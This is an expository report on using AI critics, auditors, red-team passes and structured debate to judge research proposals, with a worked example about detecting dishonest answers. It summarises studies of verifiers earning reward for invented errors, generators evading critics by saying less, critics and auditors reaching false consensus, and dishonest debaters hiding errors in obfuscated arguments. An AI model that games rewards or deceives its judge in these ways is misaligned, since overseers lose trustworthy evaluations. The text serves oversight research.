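| Critic and auditor | 3 | 87% |

A fresh context alone did not help, since one separate critic did no better than a single attempt. The system with an auditor beat the five-agent baseline, in which the critics do not communicate, but only by about five problems, which could be luck.

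On another test, which involved reviewing 100 real code changes, the critic and auditor together did worse than a single critic. Another model scored the comments by how well they matched those of human reviewers. The pair had an F1 score of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for the single critic. Qiu and Gill attribute this to false consensus, in which the two models agreed without enough evidence.

In one case they describe, the critic found a real bug but added two or three vague worries. The auditor accepted all of them and contributed another, and the scoring model classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the auditor noticed a real bug the critic had missed. The critic replied confidently without citing any code, the auditor gave in, and the bug was dropped from the review. Anyone who saw only the final review would have thought two models had independently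 approved the code.

To fix this, Qiu and Gill changed the instructions. The auditor now had to agree with the objection, disagree and cite code that contradicts it, or raise a doubt without such a citation. If the auditor cited code, the critic had to revise the objection. If the auditor only raised a doubt, the critic had to find code that confirmed the bug or drop the objection. The F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. But they wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The scoring also penalises valid objections that no human reviewer made.

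A third test, on 500 real software faults, showed a different problem. The system fixed 75.2% of them, compared with 71.6% for a single attempt, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In one case, the critic asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and the auditor didn't object that this was outside the task. The generator made unnecessary changes to deal with it, and the resulting patch failed hidden tests that the single attempt had passed.

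These results transfer only partly to research proposals. Qiu and Gill knew that this objection had done harm only because hidden tests showed which patches worked. Code can also disprove an objection, whereas a passage in a proposal shows only what the team wrote. Making the auditor cite evidence still seems sensible for proposals, because two models can talk each other into agreement on any subject, but it probably won't bring the same gains.

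### Auditing the critic's reasons

A critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *RealCritic* (2025) faults an earlier benchmark for rating a critique as good whenever the critique was right about whether the solution was correct. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows the effect of training a critic by the same standard.

Shao and colleagues wanted a verifier that could find errors in written proofs without a reference solution. Experts gave each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier listed the issues it found and gave its own score. If it used the right format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.

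Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because one step lacks a justification. The verifier misses that step, reports a nonexistent error elsewhere, and also gives the proof 0.5. The verifier receives the full reward, although its only objection is false.

The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Its training data were verifier reports that experts had rated. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score backed by an invented error could get zero reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

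The auditor measured that improvement, and the verifier had been trained to do well on the auditor's assessments, so some of the gain could be judge hacking. However, some outside evidence supports the method. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced human labelling with an automated process. They generated many verifier reports for each proof, and auditors decided by majority vote whether each report that found a problem was right. Quality checks showed that the resulting labels agreed well with experts.

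*DeepCritic* (2025) trains a single critic to do something similar. A larger model criticises each step of a solution and then criticises its own critique. The researchers merge the two critiques into training examples for the critic.

On the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues' system revised proofs until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. If each check has a 5% chance of detecting a particular error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 64 detects it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. But if all the checks miss the same kind of error, running 64 of them is no more likely to catch it than running one.

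Repeated checking also makes false objections a bigger problem. If each check has a 2% chance of inventing a flaw, a perfect proof has a 73% chance of receiving at least one false objection in 64 checks. An evaluator that rejects work after any objection would therefore reject most good work. The need for an auditor grows as the evaluator uses more critics.

Mathematics is a favourable case for auditing because experts can usually agree whether a step follows from the previous ones, even without an answer key. They agree much less about whether an objection to a definition of dishonesty is sound.

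### AI reviewers at a scientific conference

The largest test outside code and mathematics took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its submissions between August and November 2025. All 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews gave no scores, replaced no human reviewers and cost less than a dollar each.

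The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web. After drafting a review, it checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, then revised it.

Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, about 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human reviews. The table shows some of the differences in average ratings on a five-point scale.

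| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | Better by 0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | Better by 0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | Better by 0.49 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | Worse by 0.22 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

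Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly, which is a serious weakness for a funder.

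The survey measured the opinions of people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from an AI. It did not establish how many objections were true. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a more direct design, in which 45 scientists judge whether individual criticisms of papers from the Nature family of journals are correct, whether they matter and whether they have enough evidence. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a separate survey in which 56% of reviewers for ICLR 2025, another AI conference, did not support official AI reviews.

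Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt caught 43% of them and the full system caught 64%. These figures measure only recall, so a system that also raised dozens of false objections would score just as well. The stage designed to find flaws in a paper's significance caught 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45% because the system dropped some real objections when it compiled and revised its findings. An auditor can lose objections in the same way, so it should keep a record of what it rejects.

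### Two objections to the flagging proposal

Suppose the team has attached some pilot data, and the critic returns two objections.

The first objection is the earlier one about length, now tied to the sentence "We will obtain dishonest answers by instructing the larger model to mislead the user." The auditor confirms the quotation and has a program compare the pilot answers. The median length is 140 words for the dishonest answers and 90 for the honest ones. A rule that flags every answer longer than 115 words is right 80% of the time on topics reserved for testing. The objection is sound, and the team can respond by matching the lengths and rerunning the comparison.

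The second quotes "We will draw answers from all twelve topics" and objects that the small model will train on the topics used to test it. This quotation is also genuine, and a judge who read only that sentence might well believe the critic. But the auditor searches the rest of the proposal and finds "Topics 9 to 12 appear only in the final test," so the objection is false. The auditor therefore has to check that the quotation exists and also look for passages that contradict the objection.

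The critic might reply that the topics probably overlap anyway. If the auditor accepts that without evidence, they reach a false consensus. If the critic shows that topics 3 and 9 both consist of questions about medicine, that is a new objection and should be checked separately.

Some objections can't be settled this way. The critic might say that the team's definition of dishonesty wrongly excludes a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training. The auditor can confirm what the definition excludes, but can't cite a passage or run a program to show whether the exclusion is a mistake. Under Qiu and Gill's rule for code, the critic would have to drop an objection it could not support with a citation. For a research proposal, the auditor should instead mark such an objection as unresolved and pass it to the judge with the team's reply.

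## Red-team passes: searching for the case where the work fails

A red-teamer has to produce one concrete failure, such as a counterexample to a general claim, a false premise in an argument or a scenario in which a plan breaks down. A reviewer, by contrast, may return ten objections of very different weight. "The results may not generalise" is a fair review comment but not a successful attack, because it gives no case where they don't. With a concrete case, the judge only has to decide whether it is real and whether the work fails on it.

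### Why one failure is enough

Suppose a piece of work has to meet n criteria. Let r₁ be 1 if it meets the first criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to rₙ. Then

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Work that must meet every criterion scores 1 if it meets them all and 0 if it misses even one, so its overall score equals its lowest score on any criterion. A critic can therefore search for that lowest score instead of checking everything. If a biography contains 30 facts and one is false, checking them all takes 30 lookups, but a critic that correctly guesses which one is false needs only one.

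If the guess is wrong, though, the other 29 facts remain unchecked. The work's true worst case may be worse than anything the critic finds, so surviving an attack is weak evidence that the work is sound if the critic is bad at finding flaws.

The equation also holds only for pass-or-fail criteria. Work that scores 0.9 on each of ten criteria has a minimum of 0.9 but a product of about 0.35. And the equation treats every failure as fatal, so a missing reference counts as much as a meaningless main result. A funder should therefore limit the pass to criteria where a single failure would be enough to reject the proposal. The flagging proposal's first criterion, that the planned test can distinguish dishonesty from something else the small model might have learned, is clearly one of these.

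### RLAC: training a critic to find the worst criterion

*RLAC* (2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, turns this argument into a training method. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. The generator tries to maximise, and the critic to minimise, the average of

R(task, output, criterion)

where R is 1 if the output meets the criterion the critic has chosen and 0 otherwise. An ideal critic would choose a failed criterion whenever one existed, so the generator could do well only by meeting all of them.

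In the main experiment, the generator wrote short biographies. Each round of training went like this:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic makes four proposals. Each one names the sentence most likely to be wrong and states the false claim in at most eight words.
3. A validator confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence, then checks it against Wikipedia.
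4. If the claim is false, the critic's proposal becomes a good example and the biography a bad one. If the claim is true, it is the other way round.
5. Training makes both models more likely to produce outputs like their good examples.

If step 3 didn't check that the claim is in the text, the critic could earn rewards by attributing false claims to the biography.

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies of 50 people, written by the model Qwen3-8B. FactScore is the share of a biography's facts that are correct according to Wikipedia.

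| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model that scores the whole text | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Validator checks every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC's 5.7-fold reduction in checks is more impressive than its gain in accuracy. Its biographies had about 0.8 fewer wrong facts each than those produced by checking every fact, but also about 0.8 fewer correct ones. In a second experiment on programming, RLAC ran 192,000 test cases during training, compared with 7.86 million for a rival method, and its average score was slightly higher (56.6 against 55.9).

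The researchers also tried the biography task on a smaller model with parts of the method disabled. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the FactScore fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. When they kept the validator but stopped training the critic, the score was 0.825, slightly better than the full method's 0.817. But the generator had learned to avoid the critic's attacks partly by saying less, and its biographies contained only 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 for the full method.

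A research team could also protect its proposal from criticism by claiming almost nothing. A proposal to "explore whether flagging might carry over to new topics" would survive almost any attack. The funder should therefore agree with the team on exactly what the proposal claims before the pass begins, and count any later weakening of the claim against the proposal.

### When a judge has to decide whether the attack worked

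The *RLAC* team expects the method to extend to stories and scientific writing. But both of its experiments used a validator, and the run with random verdicts shows how much the results depended on it. For most objections to a research proposal, a judge would have to replace the validator.

Research on attacks against AI models shows how unreliable this can be. In these studies, the attacker tries to make a model produce something harmful, and somebody has to decide whether it did. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models. Depending on the evaluator, the attack succeeded on between 1.9% and 7.7% of a model's responses. All eight agreed on 928 responses, but the 112 disputed ones included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had counted as successes. The evaluators therefore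 disagreed mainly about the cases that mattered. One of them made the first model look more vulnerable and another the second, while the human labels showed little difference. (Those labels came from one of the researchers, so they aren't ground truth either.)

Some of the disagreements came from plain errors, such as one evaluator flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different definitions of success. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. The model had complied, but the story was unlikely to mislead anyone. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state which definition of success they are using and check whether their conclusions hold under more than one evaluator. Only five of the 76 papers they reviewed had developed their own definition of harm.

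A judge's errors matter most when real successes are rare. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, gives the expected share of attacks that a judge will count as successful:

(share of real successes accepted × a) + (share of failures accepted × (1 − a))

where a is the true success rate. Suppose 5% of attacks really work, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will then count 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%, as successful, and about two thirds of these will be false.

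The chapter also warns against comparing attack success rates measured over different numbers of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The number of attempts matters when estimating how often a system fails, but not when testing a claim that something always holds, because one genuine counterexample refutes that claim however long it took to find.

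### Rewarding varied findings

A critic rewarded for every successful attack has an incentive to repeat whatever worked last time. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attacking model that learns only to provoke profanity, even though its evaluator would also reward other bad behaviour. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the model under attack only delayed the narrowing of attacks, and by the 24th round the results with and without updates had converged.

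Several methods address this by rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, but "different" is hard to define. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that an attacker can satisfy such a reward by rewording a few strategies.

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) avoids this by defining similarity in terms of the subject itself. Its researchers looked for exploits in an ice hockey video game, meaning ways of scoring that work too reliably. They trained a series of players, and each one earned nothing for scoring in a way that resembled an earlier player's strategy. According to an expert's review, the method found exploits similar to those human testers had found. The researchers used hockey terms so that game testers could understand and adjust the definition, and they note that similarity would be harder to define this way for text.

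For a research proposal, a red team could reasonably define a finding by the assumption that an attack breaks. Three versions of the complaint about answer length would then count as one finding, since they all break the assumption that the honest and dishonest answers differ only in honesty. An attack on the choice of test topics would count as a separate finding.

Petri, an open-source tool for testing AI models, gets its variety from a list of starting scenarios instead of a reward. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and later handed it to the non-profit Meridian Labs. One model attacks a target model, and a third judges the transcript. (Petri's documentation calls the attacker the auditor, but its role is closer to the critic's.) Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 starting scenarios and 38 dimensions for the judge to score. In one scenario, the attacker plays a user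 near the start of a manic episode to test whether the target will support the user's rash plans.

If the target responds well, the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Only the attacker remembers the abandoned attempt. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the judge also scores the test itself, including whether the scenario was realistic and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. A funder could also score the test, because a critic that misread the proposal and found nothing has not really tested it.

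A fixed list can't contain a scenario nobody thought of, and a search that follows early successes may neglect everything else. *CART* (2026) combines the two approaches. It starts by testing broadly, follows weaknesses as they appear and varies later attempts. It found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, but the paper cautions that the results don't estimate how often the models fail in real use.

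### When to stop

Petri stops when the attacker ends the conversation or, by default, after 30 turns. A limit like this controls the cost, but a funder can't use it to judge how much to trust work that survived.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate what surviving a red-team pass implies about a proposal, using how often the attack succeeds against bad work and how often it appears to succeed against good work. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%, and the funder starts out thinking a proposal has a 50% chance of a fatal flaw. A sound proposal survives the pass 90% of the time and a flawed one 10% of the time, so survival cuts the odds of a flaw from 1:1 to 1:9, a probability of 10%. Surviving a second, independent pass would cut them to 1:81, or about 1.2%.

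Now suppose the attack appears to succeed against 85% of sound proposals, because the critic always finds something and the judge is easily impressed. Surviving one pass cuts the odds of a flaw only to 1:1.5, and surviving five is weaker evidence than surviving one pass of the more discriminating attack. If the attack succeeds equally often against sound and flawed proposals, the funder learns nothing from the result. To judge a red-teamer, somebody therefore has to measure its success rate on work known to be sound as well as on flawed work.

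This suggests stopping when the result of another pass would not change the decision. However, the calculation assumes that the passes are independent, and several passes by the same model may all miss the same flaw.

Random testing is slow to find rare failures. If a plan fails in 1% of situations, a tester has to try 299 random situations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in one situation in 100,000, the tester has to try about 300,000. A critic that targets weak points may find a failure much sooner, which is the main practical reason to search for the worst case instead of sampling.

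### Devil's advocates in human groups

Assigning someone to attack a proposal is an old practice. In 1587 the Catholic Church introduced a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. In research on decision-making, a devil's advocate criticises a group's plan, while in dialectical inquiry the critic also argues for an alternative.

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both seem to work better than having no opposition. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, which found that people made better judgements when they heard a devil's advocate. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research in which both techniques improved on expert advice without conflict. There is less evidence on which technique is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity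 in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two in 25 groups working on a complicated plan. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. A red-team pass is more like devil's advocacy, since the critic doesn't have to propose a better project.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes Nemeth's account of an experiment in which participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The participants all favoured a low figure, but one supposed member of the group argued for a high one, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases. People who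 faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their own view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate is known to believe the assigned position, and found that it did not. Sincere dissent led groups to suggest more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, even though the script was again the same.

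These findings don't contradict Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. The studies also measured different things. Nemeth's experiments counted thoughts and solutions and did not test whether anyone found a flaw in a plan.

### What carries over to a model told to attack

Some of the problems with human devil's advocates probably don't apply to models. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people in the role struggled to argue for things they didn't believe, or became disliked for constantly opposing the group. A model has no standing in the group to protect. It may still drift out of the role and start defending the proposal. A funder can check for this with a method described in *When Roles Fail* (2026), in which a separate model reads each text and reports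 whether it tries to support a position, undermine it or stay neutral.

Nemeth's result is harder to dismiss because the words were the same in every condition, so the difference must have come from what the audience knew about the speaker. A person who knows that a model was told to attack a proposal may likewise treat its objections as part of an exercise and become more confident in the proposal. These experiments can't show whether a model acting as judge would react the same way.

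There is also good reason to discount an assigned critic's opposition. A sincere dissenter could have agreed, so their disagreement is some evidence that the plan is flawed. A model told to attack would have objected to any plan, so only the content of its attack counts as evidence. This is a strong reason to demand a concrete failure. If the critic supplies a counterexample and a program confirms it, the critic's sincerity doesn't matter. When no program can check the objection, the funder could ask another model whether it holds, without saying where it came from or which side to take.

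### One pass on the claim about unseen topics

Suppose the team behind the flagging proposal has now matched the lengths of its honest and dishonest answers, so the earlier objection no longer applies. The proposal also defines success as a score of at least 70% on topics 9 to 12.

The small model doesn't exist yet, so the critic can attack the planned test but can't show that the model fails. Before the pass, the funder defines a successful attack as one that supplies a rule that ignores honesty but still reaches 70% on the test topics.

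The critic reasons that a model told to mislead people will sound confident, and proposes flagging every answer without a hedge such as "I think" or "as far as I know". A program applies this rule to 200 pilot answers from topics 9 to 12, half of them dishonest. It flags 78 of the dishonest answers and 26 of the honest ones. The attack succeeds because the rule classifies 152 of the 200 answers correctly (76%).

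There is some reason to think that a real model would take such a shortcut. *TraceForge* (2026) describes training a smaller model to tell a larger model's imitations of reasoning from genuine examples. The smaller model learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps, yet it scored well on examples kept out of training. The task was different from detecting lies, but the failure is the same one the critic describes.

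The attack shows that passing the test would be poor evidence for the team's claim, though the claim may still be true. The team can fix the test by adding dishonest answers that hedge and honest answers that don't.

Under the rule about varied findings, the critic gets no credit for proposing another style-based shortcut, so it turns to the number of topics. Suppose the finished model works on most topics but fails completely on one in five. If the team had picked its four test topics at random, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four missed the problem. Getting this below 5% would take 14 test topics, but the whole dataset has only 12. The team can confirm this objection with a calculator, then either add topics or limit its claim to most new topics.

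Kaur points out that test cases must also resemble the cases a system will meet in use, so the critic tries recent events, a topic the team left out. The larger model might give an answer that was true when it was trained but is now false. If the small model lets that answer through, the critic could call this a failure on a new topic. The team could reply that an outdated belief isn't a lie. Whether the team is right again depends on the definition of dishonesty, so the attack stays unresolved.

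The funder can stop the red-team pass here, because the two confirmed attacks are enough to send the proposal back. Another successful attack would not change that decision, though it might save the team a further round of revision. The revised proposal will need a new pass, since the added topics and answers could introduce new shortcuts.

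## Structured debate: the rules and the theory behind them

In a red-team pass, nobody defends the proposal. The judge hears that a crude rule about hedging would pass the planned test, but doesn't hear how the team might reply. Debate adds a model that answers the attack, and the exchange continues until the judge has a question simple enough to decide.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game as a way for people to train AI systems more capable than themselves:

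1. Two models see a question.
2. Each model states its answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most useful true information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

Training repeats the game many times, so both models get better at winning. Because the reward is zero-sum, each model gains by exposing the other's falsehoods, which discourages them from cooperating against the judge. If both could earn a reward by seeming honest, they might agree on the same falsehood.

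Suppose two models, usually called Alice and Bob in papers on debate, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have changed sides twice, but hasn't had to compare beaches or prices, because the debate follows a single line of argument. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali has already beaten Alaska.

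The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and models trained to win should learn to be honest.

### How a judge can settle a question that is too hard to check

Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test them all. So Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half with the false count.

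| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the error somewhere else but not avoided it, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. If Alice had said six and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false count to pick. The judge did four additions and one test. Doubling the range adds one split, so a debate about the primes below a billion billion would take about 60 splits and still only one test.

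Irving and colleagues extend this idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program. On its own, the program can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If a model supplies a solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. With two models, it can settle questions of the form

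∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

This means that, for the question q, there is a statement x Alice can make that the judge H accepts for every reply y Bob can make. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If longer questions can have more turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take exponentially long. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score after two champions have played the game out.

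The researchers call these results analogies and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The results show that a weak judge need not, in principle, prevent people from training much more capable models.

### What the argument assumes

The PSPACE result assumes that both models always make the best possible move, and real training may not get close to this. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could occur in training, where both models learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate also needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. The case for honesty as the best strategy was also informal. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the original proposal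 mentioned the zero-sum reward without formally analysing the game.

The judge also has to evaluate the final step correctly. This is easy if the step is checking whether 15 is prime, but people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both models accept but the judge does not. Many conclusions also rest on several pieces of weak evidence, while a debate examines one line of argument. Alice can summarise the evidence and let Bob attack any part of the summary. This works when the judge only has to add up the evidence, but it may fail when the judge has to weigh it in a more complicated way.

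Nobody can prove with mathematics alone that lies are harder to defend than truths before a human judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge models that surpass them at persuasion and deception.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They had no fix for these obfuscated arguments.

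Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims the number is prime anyway, and defends this by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. Both models know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob has to guess which one to challenge, and Alice splits that range into ten more. After a few rounds Bob is almost certainly challenging a true claim, so the judge rules for Alice.

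This doesn't contradict the PSPACE result, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption Bob could find the factors, but real models can't. A long argument about research could have the same structure. An expert might have good general grounds for doubting a forty-page argument that the flagging will carry over to new topics, and still be unable to identify the flawed paragraph.

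### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer use the ranges to hide a wrong step, because a full argument would need a line for every possible factor.

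The protocol guarantees that the honest side can win without much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer. For example, a lawyer could check a contract of any length by ruling on a fixed number of disputed sentences. But the guarantee covers only problems where people could check the entire argument given enough time.

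The researchers also allow for disagreement between human judges. In their example, Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study for a clear methodological flaw. She has to predict what share of human raters would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

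The conclusion must then be fairly insensitive to small changes in these probabilities. If shifting every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ, the number of human judgements grows with K² and not with the length of the argument. That number can still be large. At K = 1, the published formula requires 192 × 150² × ln 100 judgements, or about 20 million. A practical version could probably use far fewer, but the proof doesn't show how few.

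### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out loses the main advantage of the original game, in which the debaters discuss only a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores the splitting but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities, states whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim.

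Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's number is in the direction she named. In most rounds, the game measures this against Bob's own estimates for the next set of sub-claims, and in the last round against human judgement.

In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob no longer has to find the range that contains a factor. Suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another split like this it is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither model can find.

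An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every sub-claim and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose Alice claims that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If those ten were chosen at random, each of the 40 would have a one in four chance of being wrong, while the conclusion would be certain to fail. That is four times as likely, so ρ is 4.

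If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety and argue that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

The protection against a dishonest Alice is limited. Bob is guaranteed to win only on average over many questions. His winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice. The bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one uses the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

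An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected paper is from July 2026.

### The instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob can then object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. If a calculation confirms this, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to split that one. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on a single sub-claim.

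If the majority claim about the 60 studies is false, at most 30 of them support the drug, so at least 10 of Alice's 40 don't. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of these, even if he doesn't know which they are. If Alice instead claims that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. He can reject this argument as too sensitive.

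If each split has a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is at least 1 in 64, so 191 independent runs would give at least a 95% chance of catching it. If each split had 99 sub-claims, checking every sub-claim produced by the third round would take 970,299 judgements.

The protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee applies to every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. It still assumes that an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. In any such protocol, Bob and the judge together would still need on the order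 of ρᵈ verdicts.

When every sub-claim has to be true, ρ is the number of sub-claims. An argument with five necessary steps has a ρ of 5, hardly worse than the drug example, but a proof with 1,000 has a ρ of 1,000. For mathematics, the prover-estimator paper suggests having a computer check formal proofs and keeping debate for less exact claims. The flagging proposal probably rests on a few necessary assumptions, such as a fair choice of topics and dishonest answers that differ from honest ones only in honesty, so sensitivity shouldn't rule out a debate about it.

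### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read, a quantity they call debate query complexity. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation with a million elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob names a faulty step, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the step's two inputs and its result, which are one bit each, for a total of 23 bits. For a calculation with s steps, the total is at most log₂(s) + 3.

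The researchers proved that for any problem that efficient debate can settle, the judge needs only a number of reads proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. The judge can't do much better, because an answer that depends on every bit of the question takes at least log₂(n) reads, or about 20 for a million bits.

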